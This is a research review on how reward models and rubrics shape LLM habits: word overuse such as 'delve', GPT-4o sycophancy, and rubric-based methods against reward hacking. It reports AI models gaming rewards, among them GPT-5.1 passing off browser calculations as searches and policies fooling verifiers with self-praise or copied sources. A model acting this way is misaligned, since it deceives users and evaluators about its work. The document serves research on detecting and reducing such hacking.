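Some words that chatbots overuse became common without anyone setting out to encourage them. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 using 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They looked for words whose use had risen sharply between 2020 and 2024, excluded those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron", and kept the ones that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more often than people did when writing abstracts. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) shows the same habit in other languages, with a list of overused words for each.

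Juzek and Ward found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in likely training data. The words were also not especially common in Nigerian English, which some commentators had proposed as the source because companies hire raters in Africa. A comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 2 suggested that later training was the source. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable than human ones for the base model, but considerably more predictable for the chat model, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

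To test whether raters like such words, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without them. Across the 607 relevant ratings, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). They particularly disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because the word was already notorious. The researchers had also forced ChatGPT to include the words, which may have made those abstracts worse in other ways.

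#### A second experiment

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a better design:

1. They had two versions of Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020. Each word got a score for how much more often Instruct used it. The verb "underscore", for example, rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words.
2. The Instruct model then wrote 500 new abstracts for each of 50 papers, with no instructions about which words to use. The researchers discarded any that contained the 21 notorious words or fell outside the length limits.
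3. From the rest, they chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many high-scoring words and the other had few.
4. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and asked which abstract in each pair they preferred.

After excluding careless participants, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 ratings. People chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

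The reported p-value, below 0.01, overstates the evidence for this preference because the test treats every rating as independent, although each participant could give 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but its reported significance comes from comparing the 52.4% estimate with zero. The relevant benchmark is 50%, and the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from that, which is within the usual range of chance. Results also varied between pairs. "Nuanced" had the largest percentage increase of any word in Llama, but participants chose the high-scoring abstract containing it only 46.6% of the time.

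Even if the preference is real, it may be too small to explain the change in the model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, winning 52.4% of the time corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 points. With λ = 1/3, that would make the preferred kind of abstract only 1.3 times as common relative to the other kind, whereas "underscore" became 29 times as common. λ would have to be roughly 0.03 for the preference to have that effect, so either training amplified the preference very strongly or something else contributed.

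#### The role of fine-tuning

Llama's Instruct version had both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so comparing it with Base cannot separate their effects. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause because instruction tuning was not known to produce word overuse.

Newer evidence makes that assumption less safe. *The One-Word Census* (2026) sampled OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish a version from each stage of training, by telling each version to "Pick a word" about 200 times. The base model never answered "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, 14% of its answers were "serendipity", although the word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples. Preference training then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. Picking one word is very different from writing an abstract, but in this test fine-tuning produced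 the habit and the later stages weakened it.

Wu and colleagues, reviewing evidence up to October 2026, still consider the mechanism behind word overuse unsettled. If raters do favour these words, this would be a very clear case of unnamed reward, since their choices would teach the model a preference they might not notice. But the evidence about the reward is weakest for this case, because Juzek and Ward tested human raters and did not score the texts with a reward model. Scoring the same 30 pairs with several reward models would be an easy next step.

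### The cases side by side

Other habits have less evidence linking them to a reward. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the overuse of emphatic corrections, in which a text denies one description and then supplies another. It names human feedback as the probable main source but calls this an inference, because it does not compare a model before and after preference training.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The post calls the behaviour reward hacking but does not identify the reward responsible. The table leaves out both habits.

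| Case | On a list in use? | Did a reward favour it? | Did the model change accordingly? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creature words in ChatGPT | No, but the reward had a named target, a playful and nerdy style | Yes, in 76.2% of audited datasets; size unknown | Yes, including where the reward did not apply | Scorer error, with variety as an omitted quality |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | In the Model Spec, but not in tests before release | Probably, through user ratings and a weaker primary reward | Yes, within one update | Unnamed reward, through misweighting |
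| Overuse of words such as "delve" | Apparently not | Uncertain: raters chose such texts 52.4% of the time | Yes, but fine-tuning may explain much of it | Unnamed reward, if human feedback is the cause |

The table can contain only traits that somebody noticed and named. The goblin investigation began with a researcher who happened to have seen two odd words, and the raccoons and pigeons were found only because of that investigation. The cases therefore can't show how often training produces unlisted traits, or whether every such trait has a convenient name. They also come disproportionately from OpenAI, which has published accounts of its mistakes.

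#### Searching without a list of faults

More systematic searches reduce this problem but have their own biases. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and work out what the assistant had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, the assistant ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, for eight turns in a row. As with the goblins, each instance was harmless, and the annoyance came from repetition. But a search that starts from unhappy users will tend to miss habits that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which many people liked.

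In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in conversations with an existing model, then searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. They report that this would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The method can find only fairly common traits. For GPT-5.4, their audit of real conversations could rule out new kinds of misalignment only if they occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 turns, assuming the audit would detect any kind that appeared ten times.

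Recognizing a trait also doesn't guarantee control over it. According to its published safety results, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, up from 11.0 with GPT-5.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as a fault. Williams and colleagues write that calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these GPT-5 models. ChatGPT was mentioning goblins increasingly often during the same months, so they presumably did not class this as misalignment. That is reasonable for a safety audit, but it means a trait can be common, new and favoured by a reward without appearing in the results.

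## Whether attribute-based rewards are exploited less, and whether lists can be completed

An incomplete list of named attributes can still be better than no list, because a developer without one would usually use an ordinary reward model instead. The case for named attributes therefore requires only that there is less for a policy to exploit in a dozen named scores than in an unrestricted network.

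The case that attribute-based rewards are exploited less is strongest when the attribute scorers never saw the preference data, because they can't have learned its accidental patterns, as an ordinary reward model can. A language model prompted to rate clarity may do it badly, but there is no particular reason to expect it to repeat the mistakes of the people whose choices determine the attribute weights. Any remaining faults are in named scores, which developers can test one at a time.

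### Fourteen weights against a whole network

Go and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with compositional preference models. They prompted a language model to rate replies on 13 features, including factuality, readability, bias and repetition, and added the reply's length. They then used logistic regression to fit one weight per feature to people's choices. One version used GPT-3.5 to score the features, and another used Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reward model from Flan-T5-XL.

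Their first experiment measured how much each method depends on chance features of its training data. They trained two copies of each kind of model on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, used one copy to pick the best of up to 256 replies, and checked how much lower the other copy scored the chosen reply. The gap was much larger for the ordinary reward model than for the compositional ones.

The test for exploitation used a separate reward model as the reference in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done. The competing reward models learned from its labels, and best-of-n sampling then picked the replies they scored highest. For the compositional models, the learned and reference scores began to diverge later, and the gap between them was smaller.

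Finally, they had another language model, Claude 2, compare the best of 16 replies with a random reply from the same pool:

| Model that chose the reply | Wins, HH-RLHF | Wins, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Named features scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Named features scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both use the same underlying model. On HH-RLHF, the named features lead by 15 points, more than three standard errors. On SHP, a second preference dataset, the lead is 1.6 points and could easily be due to chance.

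These experiments are small by current standards. A model with 780 million parameters wrote the replies, and no policy was trained with reinforcement learning. Computing constraints limited the better scorer, GPT-3.5, to n = 16, a KL divergence of only about 1.8, so the results provide little evidence about how it would perform under heavy optimization. The reference was also itself a reward model. If it gave higher scores to long replies, a list that includes length would have reproduced that bias and done well on the test.

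### Using attributes to train an ordinary score

Zhang and colleagues kept the ordinary preference score and used attribute ratings to improve it. Their network outputs a single preference score, trained on pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, and a set of attribute scores, trained on HelpSteer2's ratings. Training minimizes the sum of the two errors, so both kinds of data shape the same internal representation.

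They also prove a theorem about the result. Let r_s be the single score and r_m the average attribute score. Then, for every reply,

r_m ≥ c·r_s − ε,

where c and ε are constants. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high single score guarantees respectable quality on the attributes. The main assumption is that the attribute ratings and the single score are positively correlated in the training data, which ensures that c isn't negative. That is reasonable for ordinary replies, but reward hacking consists precisely in finding replies where such correlations fail.

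The inequality nevertheless holds for every reply because ε can be as large as necessary. The theorem also assumes that the size of the representation has a fixed limit, so two weighted sums of its numbers can differ only by a limited amount. Some ε therefore exists for any two outputs, even unrelated ones. If c is 0.5 and ε is 3, a single score of 4 guarantees only that the average attribute score is at least −1, which is already certain because the scale starts at 0. The theorem is informative only when ε is small, and it doesn't show that ε is small.

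The experiments are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one collection of preferences and took the policy's prompts from another, because most earlier work had used prompts similar to those in the reward model's training data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the reference score. With reward models built on Gemma 2B, joint training beat every alternative under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and the reference score kept rising. A method that separates length from quality got worse during reinforcement learning, which suggests that correcting for one known bias wasn't enough.

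But adding attributes didn't always help. Averaging the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models did worse under best-of-n sampling than using the ordinary reward model alone. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model, which had little training data. When they built the reward models on the larger Mistral 7B, the ordinary one showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts. Joint training still gave higher reference scores there, though not by preventing exploitation.

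The jointly trained single score also worked about as well on its own as when averaged with the attribute scores. So the attribute ratings improved what the network learned, but the policy could still be trained on an ordinary score that includes u. This is a good reason to collect attribute ratings, but it doesn't guarantee that the attributes describe what the policy is rewarded for.

### Dropping criteria at random

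If the rubric is fixed, a policy can keep earning reward with the same simple trick throughout training. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this with rubric dropout. At each training step, they remove a random share of a prompt's criteria, leaving at least three, and score all the replies to that prompt on the remaining criteria.

The policy learns from how each reply compares with the others in its group. On average, dropout changes that comparison only by a constant factor, which later rescaling removes. What it adds is noise, with a variance of

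f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

if each criterion has an independent probability f of being dropped. Here wₖ is a criterion's weight and δₖ is the difference between the reply's result on it and the group's average. Suppose one reply leads its group on a single criterion with weight 4, and another leads by the same margin on four criteria with weight 1. Their total leads are equal, but the first lead is four times as noisy in variance (16 against 4). A trick that satisfies one criterion should therefore spread more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

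To measure hacking, they scored replies to a separate set of prompts every 20 steps with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These prompts had their own rubrics. The sign of hacking is a stronger judge's score that falls while the training judge's score rises. A constant bias in either judge can't produce that pattern, although a bias that changes with the style of the replies could. They also measured overclaiming, the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the averages over steps 400 to 600 were:

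| Criteria dropped | Medicine, stronger judge's score | Medicine, overclaiming | Science, stronger judge's score | Science, overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. POW3R, a method that gives extra weight to the criteria on which the current replies differ most, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

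The improvements in medicine may be chance, since nearly every setting had only one training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter policy, which had two runs with half the criteria dropped. One scored 26.2%, 3 points more than without dropout, and the other scored 23.1%, no gain. The main results table contains the better run. The paper also tests block dropout, which removes criteria with similar meanings together, and reports a 2.8-point gain over ordinary dropout for this policy. That comparison uses the worse run, and the better run beat both block-dropout runs. The science gains of 6 to 7 points are more likely to be real.

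Even if dropout works, it only makes the existing criteria harder to exploit. It adds no new criteria, so a policy still earns no reward for a quality the rubric omits.

### When the total rises and one quality falls

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 chat prompts from RubricHub and had GPT-5.4 sort the rubric criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. During training, the total reward kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated.

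The dimensions overlap, so Xia and colleagues also removed the overlap using Cholesky whitening. This method puts the dimensions in order and subtracts from each one whatever a linear regression predicts from those before it. The remaining parts of communication style and factual reliability then both fell clearly.

This remainder can fall even if the writing doesn't get worse. Suppose style scores normally rise by 0.5 points for every point of instruction following. If instruction following rises by 0.2 and style doesn't change, the remainder of style falls by 0.1. The conciseness criteria, which carry a third of the style dimension's weight, give better evidence of a decline because their score fell steadily without any adjustment. Mahmoud and colleagues had found a similar loss of brevity, but here it occurred even though the rubrics listed brevity as a criterion.

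Xia and colleagues blame two faults in the rubrics. Dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominate the total, so a policy can score higher by neglecting the others. Each prompt's rubric also covers only two to five dimensions, so some qualities may go unrewarded on that prompt.

#### Equal weight for each dimension

Their remedy for the imbalance compares replies within each dimension before combining the results. The policy writes eight replies to a prompt. For each dimension the rubric covers, the method calculates how many standard deviations each reply's score is above or below the group's average. It then averages these values across dimensions with equal weights.

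In this invented example with three replies, instruction following has 80% of the rubric's weight and style has 20%:

| Reply | Instruction following | Style | Ordinary rubric score | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.44 | −0.97 |

The ordinary score favours A, while the equal-weight score favours B, which gives up a little instruction following for much better style.

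Xia and colleagues compared this reward with the ordinary rubric and with rubric dropout. On Arena-Hard, the chat benchmark, a model judge compares replies with those of a reference model. The table gives average scores over steps 400 to 600, using the better of two dropout rates for each benchmark:

| Reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA (science) | GPQA Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
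|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 67.41 | 79.56 | 40.71 | 53.76 |
| Rubric dropout | 69.54 | 81.76 | 44.95 | 55.54 |
| Equal-weight dimensions | 72.46 | 83.16 | 49.70 | 55.68 |

The policies earned similar total rubric rewards with and without equal weighting, so the gains don't come from slower training. Equal weighting also reduced the average reply length on Arena-Hard from 5,180 to 4,496 at the last step. It helped least in medicine, where the rubrics' weights were already most balanced, as one would expect if imbalance was the problem.

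Averaging the raw dimension scores gave 64.76 on Arena-Hard, worse than the ordinary rubric, because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the average. But measuring in standard deviations can amplify verifier errors. If all eight replies are equally safe and the verifier wrongly fails one of them on safety, that mistake becomes the only variation in the safety dimension, and the method gives it as much influence as real differences in instruction following.

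### Adding back what the rubric leaves unexplained

Equal weighting can't help with a dimension that the rubric lacks altogether. For this, Xia and colleagues turn to an ordinary reward model, which may have learned to value qualities that no criterion mentions. Adding its whole score would count the listed qualities twice, so they add only the residual. They call the method residual semantic dimension completion, and its central formula is

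ũ = (z − β·a) / τ.

Here z is the reward model's score for a reply and a is the vector of the reply's scores on the rubric's dimensions, all in standard deviations from the group's average. β is the vector of coefficients from a linear regression of z on a, and τ is the standard deviation of the residuals. In terms of covariances, β = Σₐₐ⁻¹Σₐ_z and τ² = Σ_zz − Σ_zₐβ. The method removes the overlap among the rubric dimensions in the same way, then averages everything with equal weights.

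For simplicity, suppose the rubric covers one dimension and its score has a correlation of 0.6 with the reward model's. Then β is 0.6 and τ is √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8:

| Reply | Rubric score | Reward model's score | Residual ũ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.75 |

For reply A, the reward model's score matches the rubric's prediction, so the residual is zero. Reply C does poorly on the rubric but overtakes A because the reward model scores it higher than the rubric predicts. This is the intended result if C has a virtue that the rubric's author forgot, but the method has made the reward worse if C contains an impressive but invented quotation.

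Xia and colleagues tested several combinations on Arena-Hard:

| Reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 70.79 | 67.41 |
| Equal-weight dimensions | 74.25 | 72.46 |
| Reward model alone | 78.03 | 77.08 |
| Ordinary rubric plus reward model | 79.00 | 78.12 |
| Equal-weight dimensions plus reward model | 79.03 | 78.13 |
| Residual completion | 81.20 | 79.58 |

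Residual completion scored highest, 2.50 points above the reward model alone. About 1.5 of those points came from removing the overlap, since using the reward model's full score as an extra dimension scored 78.13.

The third row weakens the case for named attributes. The unrestricted reward model beat the ordinary rubric by almost 10 points. Its late average was also within a point of its best checkpoint, while the rubric's was 3.4 points below its own best, so the rubric showed more sign of over-optimization. The comparison does favour the reward model in one respect, because Arena-Hard scores replies by a language model's preferences, which are close to what a reward model learns to predict. A benchmark that counted factual errors might rank the rewards differently. Xia and colleagues tested residual completion only on chat because they had no ready-made reward models for science or medicine.

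#### What else the residual contains

The reward model in these experiments was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found to favour triple spaces and invented details. A regression on rubric scores can't distinguish a good quality that the rubric omits from a bias, and it leaves both in the residual. Rubrics don't normally mention spacing, so the reward for triple spaces would remain. A factual-reliability criterion could offset the reward for invented details, but only on prompts whose rubric includes one.

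How much bias reaches the policy depends on what else is in the residual. Suppose the rubric explains 60% of the variance in the reward model's score, virtues missing from the rubric explain 30%, and biases explain 10%. Biases then make up 25% of the residual, which the method averages with the rubric dimensions. If the residual and the rubric dimensions are uncorrelated after whitening, biases account for about 8% of the variance in the final reward when the rubric has two dimensions, and about 4% when it has five. Both shares are lower than the 10% in the reward model's score but higher than the share in the rubric, which these biases don't directly affect. Under the normal model described earlier, biases would account for the same share of the gain from optimization as of the variance in the final reward.

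By the same calculation, the method would do more harm with a better rubric. Suppose the rubric explains 90% of the variance and captures every virtue, and the remaining 10% is all bias. Dividing by τ scales this residual up to the size of a full rubric dimension. Biases then account for a third of the final variance with two dimensions and a sixth with five, compared with a tenth if the developer had used the reward model alone. Leaving out the division by τ would avoid this particular problem, because a small residual would stay small.

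Xia and colleagues don't test which features the residual rewards, and a higher benchmark score could come from restored qualities or restored biases. A direct test would compare ũ for replies with and without invented details, like those Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used. Someone could also train a policy with residual completion and count the invented details in its replies.

### Revising the criteria

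Another way to complete a list is to write down what is missing. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a formal reason to do so. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. They then prove that

‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ G · Σ|wⱼ|,

where g is the training step that the true reward would produce, ĝ is the step that the rubric produces, and the sum covers the weights of the missing criteria. G measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit on the error. The proof assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes and that the existing weights are correct, so it covers omission and nothing else.

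During training, their method has a language model compare eight replies to each prompt from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. The model turns any differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, adding about eight per prompt. One motive for the method was that earlier researchers had seen policies fool a verifier with self-praise, such as a reply that calls its own advice "the most relevant".

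Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach in *DR Tulu* to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. A language model reads several of the policy's reports and writes positive criteria for new strengths and negative criteria for new faults, such as copying sources word for word to raise the score for accurate citation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, lists these negative criteria among the remedies for rubric hacking, but adds that the causes of the hacking are still difficult to understand.

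In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair the rubric before training begins. One language model writes a reply that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms that the defect matters. In one example, the rubric asks only for the capital of France, so a reply can name Paris, place it in Asia and still get full marks. A third model then revises the rubric until the bad reply loses marks, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. The resulting rubrics were much less accurate when the first model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual reply.

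*MetaRubric* mainly addresses scorer error. In its experiments, a language model took 1,000 replies that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. The method therefore gives credit only for content that is present and supported. Between stages of training, it also clarifies the wording of criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It can't complete a list because it isn't allowed to add requirements.

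| Method | When it revises | Can it add requirements? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | At each training step | Yes | Wins on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0% |
| Shao and colleagues | At each training step | Yes | Up to 2 points above fixed rubrics on research reports |
| *Rubric Armor* | Before training | Yes | Rubrics picked the better reply in 77.1% of pairs, against 74.0% for the next-best method |
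| *MetaRubric* | Between stages of training | No | Accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 10.6 with ordinary training to 13.0 |

Revision seems to help, but some of the gains are smaller than they look. Rezaei and colleagues report an AlpacaEval gain of 8.6 points, which falls to 2.4 after adjustment for length. The method in *Rubric Armor* led in 13 of 15 comparisons of trained policies, including all those with controls for length or style. The paper treats this as only indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

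*MetaRubric*, which revises its rubric during training, also trained a fresh policy on the final rubric without further changes. This recovered only 5.0% of the method's improvement over the untrained model on HealthBench-Hard, and 20.7% on a benchmark of dental X-rays. On HealthBench-Hard, the fresh policy scored 9.0, lower than the 10.6 from ordinary training on the original rubric. Each result comes from a single run, but they suggest that the revisions suited one policy's errors at particular moments and didn't produce a better permanent list.

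#### Traits that the designers did not foresee

None of the main experiments on these four methods tests a trait that the designers had deliberately hidden. They compare benchmark scores, which can improve for many reasons. Rezaei and colleagues came closest to a discovery when their method produced the criterion that a reply "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which is close to the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues later measured in policies trained on fixed rubrics. Nobody had supplied this criterion, although the instructions did ask for ones that separate helpful replies from "those gaming the system". So a language model can name a fault during training that the rubric's writers left out. Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure whether the policy then listed fewer unnecessary items.

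The design of these methods also determines which traits they can find. Shao and colleagues compare replies from the same policy and discard any criterion on which all the replies get the same score. This saves effort, but it also discards the criterion that would detect a bad habit once the habit has spread to every reply. Rezaei and colleagues tried taking comparison replies from the previous version of the policy and from the starting model. The two worked about equally well on benchmarks, but the starting model should be better for detecting slow drift, since consecutive versions may look almost identical. Neither choice would easily catch a habit like the goblins in ChatGPT, which was a problem mainly across conversations.

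The planted preferences of Wang, Hao and colleagues would make a good test. Researchers could add a secret bonus for blessings, run one of these methods without mentioning the bonus, and see whether a criterion against blessings appears and whether the habit then fades. The habit might persist even if the criterion appears. If the rubric score runs from 0 to 1 and has 26 equally weighted criteria, failing the new one would lower the score by only about 0.04, while the planted bonus was worth 0.5, so the policy would keep writing blessings.
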